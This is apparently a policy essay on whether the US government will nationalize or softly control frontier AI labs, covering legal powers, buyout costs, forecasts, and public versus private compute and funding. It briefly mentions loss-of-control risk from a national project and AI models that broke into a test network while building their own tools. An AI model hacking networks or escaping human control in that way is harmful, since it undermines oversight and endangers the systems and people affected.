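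Wartime seizures are closer to a takeover of AI development in one respect, because the government took control of existing businesses. In April 1917 the US Navy took over most private radio stations, and that December the government took control of the railways. It paid the railway companies a guaranteed income and returned the lines in 1920. The navy wanted to keep control of radio after the war, but Congress did not agree. In June 1941 soldiers seized a North American Aviation plant in California to end a strike that was holding up military aircraft, and the government returned the plant within weeks.

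A lab that refused to supply the military in wartime would fit this pattern. But a seized railway keeps most of its value because the track stays in place and the staff still need jobs, whereas an AI lab's most important people could resign immediately, and its model would be out of date within months. A seizure might therefore give the army the use of a current model but leave it without a successor.

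From 1954 the US government relaxed its monopoly on nuclear power and let private companies build and own power stations under licence. AI began in private hands, so the precedent shows only that a state can release a dangerous technology after developing it. The release also depended on a physical difference between civilian and military uses that AI lacks. Most power stations use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, while a bomb typically needs about 90 per cent, so inspectors can tell the two uses apart.

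### What American law allows

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the most useful existing law for a government that wants more control. It lets the president require companies to accept defence contracts and put them ahead of other work. It also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities needed for defence.

Suppose a chipmaker can deliver 100,000 chips this quarter and private labs have ordered all of them. If the government places a DX-rated order for 80,000, the chipmaker must fill that order first, leaving 20,000 for the labs. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that the government might in effect ban frontier training outside its own project by taking most of the available compute with such orders. The government would not need to own any AI companies to do this.

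The text of the act appears to allow this, but Hastings-Woodhouse says its feasibility is contested, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts. President Biden used the act much more modestly in a 2023 executive order, which required developers to report safety-test results and large computing clusters. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

The act is less suited to forcing a company to change its product. The rules for priority orders let a supplier refuse an order for something it does not supply, and an AI company could argue that it does not supply a version of its model without safeguards. The original act also let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953.

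A president who took over AI development without clear legal authority could lose in court. In April 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered the seizure of most American steel mills to prevent a strike. Within two months, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so without authorization from Congress. Under that ruling, Congress could still pass a law authorizing a takeover of AI development. A Cairo Review article reports that a recent draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence, but interprets this as contingency planning.

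The Constitution also requires the government to pay owners for property it takes. Schneier and Sanders mention talk of trillion-dollar valuations for OpenAI and Anthropic. At that price, buying one of them would cost five times the annual federal research budget of about $200 billion. A collapse in the companies' value would remove much of this obstacle, so the financial route to ownership is legally the easiest. The military routes do not require ownership, because contracts and priority orders already give the Pentagon much of what it wants.

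### Designs for a government project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralise AGI development, but describes how it could do so more safely. Congress would create a board of technical experts with binding authority over major decisions, such as whether to train a new model or give an existing one wider access. Both leaders and technical staff could trigger an emergency pause. Technical teams would report to leaders at regular intervals, whenever they increased computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model showed any dangerous ability on a set list.

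Urgent warnings would travel through a channel modelled on one that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959. In its first year, that system cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The project would also need to be able to abandon the race if its scientists could not make the system safe. That would be very hard in practice, since a president who believed that China was three months behind would have a strong reason to overrule the board.

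Aschenbrenner thinks the government's existing checks and balances are safer than trusting a company, and wants the Senate to confirm the project's leaders. But Harry Truman, as vice president, did not know what the Manhattan Project was building. Katzke and Futerman doubt that such checks would survive, because a system strong enough to overpower foreign armies would also give those who controlled it enormous power at home, and a secret race would leave the public little chance to object. Barnett and Scher, who want an international halt to frontier AI, rate a US national project as high-risk for loss of control, war and lasting authoritarian rule, but low-risk for misuse by terrorists, since fewer people could get hold of the models.

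### A race that could start the war it is meant to prevent

Katzke and Futerman make the most serious objection to a state project. If superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, China and Russia would have good reason to see an American project as a threat to their survival and to attack it before it was finished. They might consider a limited attack less dangerous than waiting, because they could hope that the United States would not respond with nuclear weapons. This incentive grows stronger as the military case for the project becomes more convincing.

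Supporters of a race often treat it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which both sides prefer mutual restraint and race only if they expect the other to. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 4 to each country, racing alone 3, a race between both 2, and holding back while the other races 1. If a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so restraint is better when *p* is above one half. If racing alone were worth 5, as in a prisoner's dilemma, racing would be better for every value of *p*.

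The conclusion depends on how dangerous governments believe a successful project would be for its owner. Katzke and Futerman rank racing alone below mutual restraint because the winner might provoke a war or lose control of the system. A president who thought those risks were small would rank racing alone first and race anyway, so the objection shows that a race may be unwise but not that it is unlikely.

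Katzke and Futerman want inspections so that each side can be more confident that the other is holding back. Aschenbrenner instead wants the United States to win the race and then offer other countries a share of the benefits if they give up their own projects. China would have to accept that offer from a rival that would soon be strong enough to withdraw it.

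## The case that private firms will keep building frontier AI

Some people agree with Aschenbrenner about how powerful AI will become but don't expect a government project to follow. On the market view, AI will be an ingredient in thousands of products, armies will buy it as they buy electricity or steel, and companies will decide which models to train and release. On the soft-nationalization view, the companies will stay private, but officials will want and get much more say over frontier models than an ordinary customer has, and companies will increasingly need the government's agreement to train and release them.

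### AI as an ingredient

Supporters of the market view can accept that AI companies will spend a hundred times more, that the resulting systems will do all mental work, and that no army will be able to compete without them. They deny that a government takeover of AI development follows. Every tank and missile factory depends on electricity, yet the US government never gathered the country's electrical engineers at a secret site. The same is true of steel, explosives and computers. The US Air Force protects the B-2 bomber by guarding its blueprints and the last few steps of production, without needing to keep power generation secret. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the government oversees so much of the supply chain.

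Whether AI is more like electricity or a bomb depends on how much a military must add to a model to make it useful. Aschenbrenner himself writes that models need tools and background information. In one of his examples, GPT-4 alone solved about 2 per cent of a set of real software problems, while the agent software Devin solved between 14 and 23 per cent. A navy could therefore rent the same model as anyone else and combine it with secret sonar recordings and war plans, which a spy who stole the model would not get.

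However, a rival that steals a model can add its own tools and data, and models need less help than they used to. The Astra models that broke into the Zero Energy test network built their own tools along the way. Such a model is much closer to a finished weapon than electricity is, so the argument is stronger for submarines than for hacking.

The historical evidence for the market view is mixed. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* (2025), by Anderson-Samways and Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, presents data on 35 American innovations. It counts a project as government-led if the government decided when development started and stopped and also acquired the result. The government led 40 per cent of general-purpose technologies, 57 per cent of technologies with both helpful and harmful uses, and 78 per cent of projects that cost more than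 0.1 per cent of GDP, but only 23 per cent of landmark AI models.

The government mostly led through private contracts and groups of laboratories, and none of the 35 cases was a nationalization. The data support the claim that a state can get what it needs without owning the maker, but the state has often been much more than a customer. Electricity is not in the sample because several countries developed it. It is an awkward example anyway, since France nationalized most of its power industry in 1946 and Britain followed in 1948, though not to protect military secrets.

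### Control without ownership

The soft-nationalization view begins with the obstacles to a full takeover. Some frontier labs belong to companies such as Google, which is worth well over $1 trillion and has built its plans around its models, so separating the lab from the rest of the business would be very hard. Shareholders would fight a takeover in court. American officials have mostly favoured private competition since the 1980s, and many credit it for the country's lead in AI.

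Officials may not need to own AI firms to achieve their main goals, which are to keep the best models away from China, prevent dangerous uses and give their own agencies access. At least 13 kinds of measure could help, and most have a precedent in another field.

| Measure | What the government might do to AI labs | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Station inspectors inside them | Federal inspectors work on site at US nuclear power plants |
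| Management | Choose directors or executives | In 2008 the government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and replaced their chief executives |
| Joint projects | Develop models with them | Public agencies and universities worked together on the Human Genome Project |
| Limits on development | Require approval for large training runs, or ban them | In 2014 the US government paused funding for some research that could make viruses more dangerous |
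| Limits on customers | Forbid sales to named buyers | US firms need a licence to supply foreign organisations on the Commerce Department's Entity List |
| Limits on use | License each application | Companies need federal approval to sell a new drug |
| Limits on compute | Cap or allocate chips | Since 2022 US firms have needed licences to sell the most advanced AI chips to China |
| Rules for staff | Require security clearances or restrict travel | The Manhattan Project restricted its scientists' travel |
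| Research secrecy | Classify important methods | The Pentagon classified its work on stealth aircraft |
| Cybersecurity | Set standards and require reports of break-ins | US defence contractors must report cyber incidents within 72 hours |
| Containment | Require an off switch that officials can use | US stock exchanges must halt trading when prices fall too far |
| Shareholding | Take a minority, majority or full stake | In 1976 a government-backed company, Conrail, took over several bankrupt railways |
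| Profits and tax | Cap returns or tax windfalls | In 1980 Congress put a windfall tax on crude oil |

The government can combine these measures to suit the problem. If China lured away American researchers with enormous salaries, officials might restrict travel and pay for joint research. If a small biotechnology company built a model that made it easy to design lethal viruses, the government might buy the company. That would be far easier than buying Google, so the soft-nationalization view allows for a takeover in exceptional cases.

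The Cairo Review describes a path to greater state control in three stages: visibility, conditional permission and operational integration. A lab whose model is very good at finding software flaws might at first only have to report its test results. Later it could sell the model only to approved users. Finally, officials would run a version in a classified facility and direct some of the lab's computing capacity.

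The Cairo Review expects the leading labs to end up like defence contractors, with private owners, security clearances, classified work and an obligation to serve the government first in a crisis. But unlike defence contractors, AI labs mostly don't depend on government money. Lockheed Martin gets nearly three-quarters of its sales from the US government. Anthropic's Pentagon contract of July 2025 was worth at most $200 million, while its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone was $16.8 billion, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI accelerează o finanțare de 30 de miliarde de dolari* (2026), which draws on Reuters. If the Pentagon had paid the full $200 million in that quarter, the payment would have made up about 1 per cent of the company's revenue.

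A government threat to stop buying is therefore weak. The government has more leverage through things the labs can't easily get elsewhere, such as power connections, building permits and permission to sell abroad. It can also work through the few cloud companies that host the models. According to The Cairo Review, these companies may become informal regulators. But if Washington intervenes unpredictably, foreign customers may prefer open Chinese models that American officials cannot withdraw.

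One objection to the soft-nationalization view is that the obstacles to a takeover would matter little to a frightened government. If the president believed a private company was about to build a superintelligence, officials would probably find the money and the legal authority. The usual reply is that alarm would build over several years and officials would try milder measures during that time, so a takeover would depend on whether those failed. This reply is plausible if AI progresses steadily, but much less so if it leaps ahead suddenly.

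Another problem is that "nationalization" can cover almost anything. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, says that the nationalization of AI has already begun, counting subsidies, export controls and small stakes in companies, such as one that India may take in Sarvam AI. By that definition, the prediction that AI will be nationalized can hardly fail. The prediction is more informative if nationalization means that officials can overrule a company on an important decision, such as whether to release a model.

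Owning shares in a company doesn't necessarily give a government control over it. The US government paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9 per cent of the chipmaker Intel in 2025 and got no seat on the board. Asked about similar stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, Trump told TIME "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) describes Altman's idea that each leading company should give the government a 5 per cent stake. A stake of that size in OpenAI would be worth about $70 billion at the valuation under discussion in October 2026, but it would not by itself let officials stop a training run.

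Senator Bernie Sanders wants a much larger stake. PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes* (2026) describes his plan to transfer half the stock of the largest AI companies to a public fund, with voting shares and equal representation on their boards. That would give the government real control. A small stake could also grow. In *Automatic for the people?* (2026), the Reuters columnist Mike Dolan reports that the Intel stake had risen about fivefold in value by June, and that Trump thought he should have asked for more.

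### Whether staff would stay

Participants in Anderson-Samways and Delaney's forecasting workshop warned that nationalization might lead employees to resign in protest or move to another company or a foreign competitor. AI researchers have shown they can act together. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within days. But in 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter opposing the company's work on Project Maven, and only about a dozen reportedly resigned.

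The OpenAI staff had an unusually good alternative, since Microsoft had offered them jobs. If the government took over one lab, rival labs would make similar offers. If it took over all the American labs, researchers who wanted to leave would have to go abroad or change fields. A buyout would also pay employees for their shares, and many could then afford to stop working.

The loss of staff would also depend on who ran the project. Military or intelligence control might exclude foreign nationals, which one workshop participant thought would be a substantial loss given how many work at the leading labs. Four participants said government laboratories were far behind private ones, especially in talent. A project run by contractors, as General Electric ran the Hanford plutonium works, could keep the existing managers and salaries. The likely loss of staff is therefore a strong argument against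 moving development into a government laboratory, but a weaker one against government command of private labs. The argument will also weaken if AI systems take over more of the research.

### The price of a buyout

OpenAI was worth $852 billion in March 2026 and was discussing a valuation above $1.4 trillion in October, according to Mediafax. Anthropic wanted a valuation of about $2 trillion in its stock market listing, though some investors thought $1.5 trillion was more reasonable. Buying both companies at those prices would cost the government between $2.9 trillion and $3.4 trillion, or about three years of American defence spending. The government would also have to separate Google's AI lab from its parent company or leave a leading competitor in private hands.

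In an emergency, Congress could probably fund the purchase. It would cost roughly a tenth of annual US output, about the share that Congress committed to the Covid response in early 2020. The government could borrow the money and would own two valuable companies in return. But a takeover could reduce their value. If the government paid $3 trillion and the companies lost a third of their value because researchers and foreign customers left, taxpayers would lose $1 trillion.

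The government would then have to pay for new chips and models. *The AI Balance of Power*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, quotes OpenAI researchers who think private spending on advanced AI may exceed the military research budgets of nearly every country. Investors now cover most of that spending, including the failures. A government that can already use the models has little financial reason to take over these costs.

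Besides the legal difficulties over money, the Cairo Review lists disputes over intellectual property, liability, competition law and the Constitution that would take a long time to settle. For example, a court might have to decide whether the government could use research that a lab shares with its cloud provider, and a frontier model could be out of date before the court ruled.

### Suppliers that set their own limits

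Both views assume that a government can rely on a company it does not own. That assumption is weaker for AI than for most weapons. An AI company may be able to withdraw a model that runs on its cloud, or replace it with one that refuses certain orders, whereas a manufacturer cannot stop an army from firing shells already delivered.

In an online Q&A in early 2026, a software developer asked Katherine Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, whether government contracts would require the company to give the Pentagon access to an AGI. Mulligan said no and added, "We control which models we deploy", according to SoylentNews, which reposted coverage from Fortune and others. But the Pentagon had recently threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, so it was unwilling to leave all such decisions to its suppliers.

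A government can protect itself against a supplier's refusal without buying the company. It can keep a fixed version of a model on its own servers, agree the permitted uses in advance and buy from several companies. If each of four suppliers had a 20 per cent chance of refusing a particular use, and their decisions were independent, all four would refuse only 0.16 per cent of the time. In practice the decisions would not be independent, because researchers move between companies and often share objections. Using several suppliers also helps less if one model is far better than the rest, as the military found when it kept using Claude after the order to drop it.

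Most military work falls well within these limits. Anthropic's two restrictions still left the Pentagon free to use Claude for planning, intelligence and logistics. The greater danger for the military is a refusal or withdrawal during a war. This gives officials a strong reason to demand guaranteed access, but a weaker reason to own the lab.

### Published forecasts

The most careful forecast comes from Anderson-Samways and Delaney's workshop, where six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy answered questions about the first "AIR-10", a system that makes leading teams' research on AI methods ten times faster. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, 82 people answered a broader question, *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025). Octagon AI summarises a market on the prediction site Kalshi in which traders had exchanged only 419 contracts, so a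 few people could move the price. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed AI experts about limits on releases, which matter more for soft nationalization.

| Source | Date | Question | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson-Samways and Delaney | 2025 | If AIR-10 first appears in the United States by the end of 2035, will a US government-led project have built and acquired it? | 34% |
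| Anderson-Samways and Delaney | 2025 | On the same condition, will the project have begun in a private lab and moved to a government one before it was finished? | 4% |
| Metaculus | Late 2025 | Before 2029, will the US government take control of any US AI company or project? | 20% |
| Octagon AI, on Kalshi | Spring 2026 | Will the US government take operational control of any private AI company or project before 2030? | 40% |
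| Forecasting Research Institute | May–June 2026 | Will the US, UK or EU restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030? | 50% |

The 4 per cent figure is based on a very narrow definition of nationalization, which excludes government takeovers of a lab before the final training run begins or after it ends. Some participants thought a takeover afterwards was more likely. The 34 per cent figure is closer to hard nationalization in the sense of direct command, because the government would decide when to start and stop training and would acquire the model. Most of it comes from a government-led consortium of labs (14 per cent) and a single private contractor (9 per cent). Several participants thought officials would rather not favour one lab over the others, and one pointed out that a consortium might need coordination more than public money.

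Workshop participants put the chance of a government-led project well below the 59 per cent estimated by a statistical tool that used past projects and gave the five groups of innovations equal weight. The experts averaged 40 per cent and the professional forecasters 28 per cent. Participants raised their forecasts somewhat after seeing the historical data, but four expected officials to let the private sector lead, and four thought AIR-10 might arrive before the government could organise a project. The average 90 per cent confidence interval ran from 11 to 61 per cent, so the workshop is weak evidence against either Aschenbrenner or the market view.

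The gap between Metaculus and Kalshi is harder to explain. The Metaculus forecast implies a risk of about 7 per cent a year. At that rate, the risk over the Kalshi contract's longer period would be about 23 per cent, well below Kalshi's 40 per cent. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic may have raised expectations in early 2026, or the Kalshi price may reflect thin trading. The forecasts in Metaculus' *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030?* were 40 per cent for hard nationalization and 75 per cent for soft nationalization at any frontier AI company, but only two people had answered.

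In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert gave a 25 per cent chance of a restricted release by 2028 and a 75 per cent chance by 2034. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two models. The order didn't count as a restricted release because Anthropic had already released the models. The experts were therefore predicting restrictions imposed before release, not government intervention in general.

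Foreign policy experts mostly expect power to move towards companies. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future* (2026), Brandt and Segal report that 75 per cent of respondents expected nonstate actors to gain leverage over the state by 2035, and almost 70 per cent expected frontier AI labs to be the most powerful of these actors. The survey did not cover nationalization, and labs could gain influence over policy while also facing more rules, but the result still counts somewhat against the soft-nationalization view.

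### Evidence that would count against each view

The market view would be hard to defend if officials could regularly stop a company from training a model or selling it to civilians, because that would show that the government needs more than purchasing and secrecy. The American intervention in model releases in 2026 is early evidence against the market view, though it would matter less if it proved to be a brief exception. A requirement that every frontier lab get approval before each large training run would be much stronger evidence, even if every lab stayed private.

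The soft-nationalization view would be wrong about the government's restraint if Washington seized a major lab without first trying milder measures, and wrong about the government's power if, over several years, companies released models against officials' objections and suffered no consequences. A small, non-voting government stake in OpenAI would not help decide between the two views, because the company could still train and release whatever it liked.

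## Who pays for, builds and owns frontier AI

Private companies build nearly all of the leading AI models, mostly with private money and on machines that other private companies own. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, counts 95 notable models for 2025. Companies built 87 alone and five more with universities. One came from academia alone and two from other kinds of organisation. OpenAI led with 19, followed by Google with 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba with 11.

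No government laboratory appears among the developers listed. The closest is Tsinghua University, a public university in Beijing, which helped develop four models. Most of these were probably joint projects, since only one model in the count came from academia alone. The count may overstate universities' contribution to the most capable systems, because a model can be notable for its influence on research without being near the frontier.

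### Public and private money

The US government awarded about $20.4 billion for AI work from 2013 to 2024, including about $5.9 billion in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, about 49 times the government's 2024 awards. The private figure excludes what companies such as Google spend on AI from their own profits.

Most of the public money pays for research rather than products. Grants made up $15.9 billion of the twelve-year total, and ordinary contracts made up $3.9 billion. Another $650 million went through "other transaction agreements", which let agencies buy prototypes without following the usual purchasing rules. The median grant was $304,000, while developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, about a thousand times as much.

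The Pentagon awards most of the public money for AI contracts, but it is not the largest public funder of AI. In 2024 it accounted for 74 per cent of the $810 million in contracts and other transactions, but only 2 per cent of grants. Its awards totalled about $710 million. The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the National Institutes of Health, provided about three times as much, and the National Science Foundation more than two and a half times as much.

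The frontier companies hardly need this money. The Pentagon's four contracts of July 2025 have a combined ceiling of $800 million, and Anthropic alone took in that much roughly every four and a half days in the third quarter of 2026.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks what goes into AI development, also estimates that the private share of global AI computing capacity rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025. Government and academic laboratories ran many of the leading early machines, but while public capacity kept growing by a factor of 1.8 a year, private capacity grew by a factor of 2.7.

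Those growth rates imply an even larger private share, about 88 per cent by 2025. In 2019 the ratio of private to public capacity was 40 to 60, or about 0.67. If it grew by a factor of 2.7/1.8, or 1.5, each year for six years, it would be 0.67 × 1.5⁶, or about 7.6, which gives a private share of 7.6/8.6.

The gap between 88 and 80 per cent may arise because a growth rate fitted to a whole period need not match the first and last years exactly. The published rates are also rounded, and rates of 2.65 and 1.85 would give 85 per cent. If the two measurements were five years apart instead of six, the result would be about 84 per cent.

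The data also include machines owned jointly by public and private bodies. If these held a tenth of all capacity in 2025, and the rest was split 88 to 12 between private and public machines, private machines would hold about 80 per cent of the total and public machines about 10 per cent.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Its *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips as the cloud company's, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. A government that took over OpenAI would get its models, and its staff if they stayed, but not most of the data centres OpenAI trains on. The government would have to keep renting from Microsoft, Oracle and others, or take over their machines as well.

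### Support outside the spending figures

The public spending figures understate how much governments help AI companies. The public purchasing database omits classified contracts and several kinds of help that cost the government little cash or that it gave long ago.

**Tax relief.** A US law of July 2025 lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment such as servers in the year they buy it. A company that buys $10 billion of servers and pays tax at 21 per cent would save $2.1 billion at once, instead of $420 million a year for five years. At a discount rate of 8 per cent a year, getting the saving early is worth about $290 million. If all companies together bought $400 billion of such equipment in a year, the benefit would be about $12 billion, twice the public AI awards of 2024.

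**Land and permits.** In January 2025 President Biden ordered three departments to lease federal land for private data centres and to speed up permits and grid connections. President Trump issued his own data centre order that July. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic is paying up to $15 billion a year to rent one of xAI's data centres and part of another. A permit that let a site of that size open six months early could be worth up to $7.5 billion in rent, and no budget would record it as support for AI.

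**Chip subsidies and loans.** The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion for chip factories, including up to $6.6 billion for the Arizona plants of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes almost every leading AI chip. The Pentagon is already authorised to lend up to $200 billion to strategic industries, and wants $20 billion to cover the expected cost of the loans. Those loans are for the whole defence industry, and it is unclear how much would reach AI companies.

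In the 1950s the US Navy's research office paid for Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an ancestor of today's neural networks. Publicly funded universities did much of the work that followed, long before it had commercial value. This support is hard to put a price on and gives the government no legal claim on the models that came from it.

Stanford HAI notes that public bodies can also use many private clusters through commercial cloud services, so a government can have far more computing power available than it owns. But as a cloud customer, it has only the rights in its contract, and in a shortage it may have to compete with OpenAI for the same chips.

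Together, these kinds of support make the state a much bigger backer of AI than its grants and contracts suggest, but they do not give it ownership. A tax deduction goes to any company that buys the equipment, and the company still decides what to train.

### The Pentagon's request for 2027

The Pentagon has asked for the money to become a large owner of AI machines itself. It requested $1.45 trillion for the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October 2026. Of this, $1.1 trillion was ordinary funding that Congress approves each year. The administration wanted the other $350 billion as one-off money through budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists $102.5 billion of the one-off money for AI and autonomy.

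| Item | Request | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Drone Dominance | $53.6 billion | Drones, defences against drones, and the logistics, software and training to operate them |
| Sovereign AI Infrastructure | $46.0 billion | Data centres and chips, mostly owned by the government |
| AI-Enabled Deterrence | $2.4 billion | Classified |
| Extra money for projects in the AI strategy | $0.5 billion | Automation of cyber, intelligence, manufacturing and maintenance work |

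The Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had $225 million in 2026, and the request for 2027 was $54.6 billion, according to The Cipher Brief's *The Pentagon’s $54 Billion Bet on Autonomous Warfare*. Little of the requested money is for AI itself. The software that lets drones work together would get $4.5 billion, or about 8 per cent. Buying uncrewed vehicles would take $16.9 billion, defending against enemy drones $14.4 billion, and a supply network $13.5 billion.

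The $46 billion matters more for who builds frontier AI. The department complains that it buys chips in disconnected clusters as the need arises. It wants shared, government-owned machines, including regional centres that support a "strategic training core". The department has not publicly settled whether this would involve training large models from scratch or fine-tuning commercial ones on military data. Some of the money would also go to machines that contractors own and operate.

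*Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* (Edwards, 2026) reports that, within this effort, the AI Arsenal programme would spend $29.5 billion on supercomputers and secure data centres. That would be enough to put the Pentagon among the world's larger owners of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that the hardware for one planned Oracle cluster, equivalent to about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips, costs $6.6 billion, or $22,000 per H100 equivalent. At that price, $29.5 billion would buy the equivalent of about 1.3 million H100s if none of it went on buildings or power. OpenAI had about 1.7 million at the end of 2025.

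But OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year. The company's president testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, more than the Pentagon's $46 billion request. The Pentagon would also spread its money over several years. By the time the government's machines were running, they would probably be well behind the frontier.

The plan also has no secure funding. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* reports that one part of it, a $4.2 billion purchasing line, had received nothing in 2025 or 2026 and relied entirely on reconciliation. *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026) reports that by July, senior Republicans on the spending committees had said another reconciliation bill was not an option. Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells planning software to the military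 and would benefit from more AI funding, but the Republicans' opposition is public.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* moves nearly $69 billion of the one-off money into the ordinary defence bill, where Congress can renew it each year. The committee argues that one-off payments alone can't sustain progress on munitions, drones or missile defence. About $281 billion still has no source. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that in mid-October Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, was still asking for $50 billion in reconciliation money for drones and other autonomous systems.

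### The Genesis Mission's money and machines

The Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science within a decade, already has projects under way, but on a far smaller scale. It had 297 projects by October 2026, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

President Trump's order founding the Genesis Mission committed no money, the American Institute of Physics (AIP) noted at the time. Much of the $5 billion or more that about 15 federal agencies have since pledged looks like existing research money under a new name. Most of the first roughly $614 million comes from the Energy Department's regular annual budget, according to IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*. The 2025 tax and spending law added $150 million for civilian science and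 $115 million for the agency that looks after nuclear weapons. Darío Gil, who runs the mission, has disputed reports that it is diverting funds from other research (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

Congress has been unwilling to pay for much more. Both chambers rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. A Senate draft in November would allow up to $467.8 million for Genesis work across three offices, less than 1 per cent of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. Gil told FedScoop that funding limits the mission's impact.

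Private companies have promised about half as much as the agencies. According to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026), Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others had put $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits into the mission's consortium by October. Companies usually value such credits at their own prices, so the real cost to them is probably lower. These contributions mean that government scientists are relying on the frontier companies for models rather than building rivals.

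The projects are mostly applied science. The 12 second-phase projects in Executive Gov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* include a computer model of a fusion device, a search for better ways to extract rare-earth elements, and an assistant that helps tune a machine for separating rare isotopes. A narrow model may be the best tool for many of these projects, and none requires a new frontier model. First-phase awards are worth $500,000 to $750,000, and second-phase awards are worth $6 million to $15 million over three years, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*.

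A few awards do pay for building models. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reported that the mission's first $320 million, in December 2025, included $30 million for an AI models consortium led by Argonne National Laboratory. The $30 million is a large grant for academic research but a small fraction of the cost of one leading commercial system.

### Whether any state programme trains models near the frontier

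The mission's first dedicated supercomputer, Lux, opened to scientists in November 2026 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* calculates that it has just over 4,000 AMD chips. AMD and the government share the cost. Half of its time is for Genesis projects, and the rest is for sale. Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* reports that El Capitan is the most powerful American machine on the public TOP500 ranking. The government built El Capitan mainly to simulate nuclear weapons.

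Argonne wants a much bigger centre, with 100,000 chips. But it hopes private investors will provide most of the money, and Nvidia has already signed up as a partner (Smith, 2026, *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center*).

| Machine or programme | Position | Approximate size in H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Lux | Open since November 2026 | 10,000 |
| El Capitan | In use, mainly for nuclear simulation | 44,000 |
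| Argonne's planned centre | Seeking partners in July 2026 | 250,000, if it uses Nvidia's Blackwell chips |
| The Pentagon's AI Arsenal | Requested, without secure funding | 1.3 million at most |
| OpenAI | End of 2025 | 1.7 million |

Lux could still train a fairly large model. At its peak it performs 20 × 10¹⁸ operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic. Training often needs 16-bit arithmetic, which runs at about half that speed, and a typical run might achieve 40 per cent of the peak. That leaves 4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations a second. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so Lux could train a model of that size in about 58 days if it did nothing else.

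But GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and Epoch AI estimates that the computation used in frontier training runs has since grown by a factor of four to five each year, though its data after early 2025 are limited. At the lower rate, a frontier run at the end of 2026 would need about 180 times as much computation as GPT-4 and would occupy the whole of Lux for nearly 29 years. Better algorithms could shorten this considerably, but the companies would have most of those algorithms first.

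No publicly known US government programme trains models near the frontier or has the computers to do so. A secret one is possible but unlikely. At $22,000 per H100, the Pentagon's $2.4 billion request for classified AI work would buy the equivalent of about 110,000 chips, or 6 per cent of what OpenAI had. Other secret budgets could add to that, and Epoch AI cannot identify the owners of a significant minority of the world's chips. But OpenAI's data centres draw about 1.9 gigawatts, roughly the output of two nuclear reactors. To keep a project of that size secret, the government would have to hide its power supply as well as its spending. It would also have to recruit several hundred leading researchers, whose rivals would notice their absence.

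An agency that wants a secret capability can adapt a model that a company has already trained, as the National Security Agency is reportedly doing with Anthropic's Mythos. This gives it a model close to the frontier for a small fraction of the cost of training one. But that model will be behind the newest ones within months, and the agency will have to go back to a private company for a replacement.

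## How much control the United States gained over AI firms in 2026

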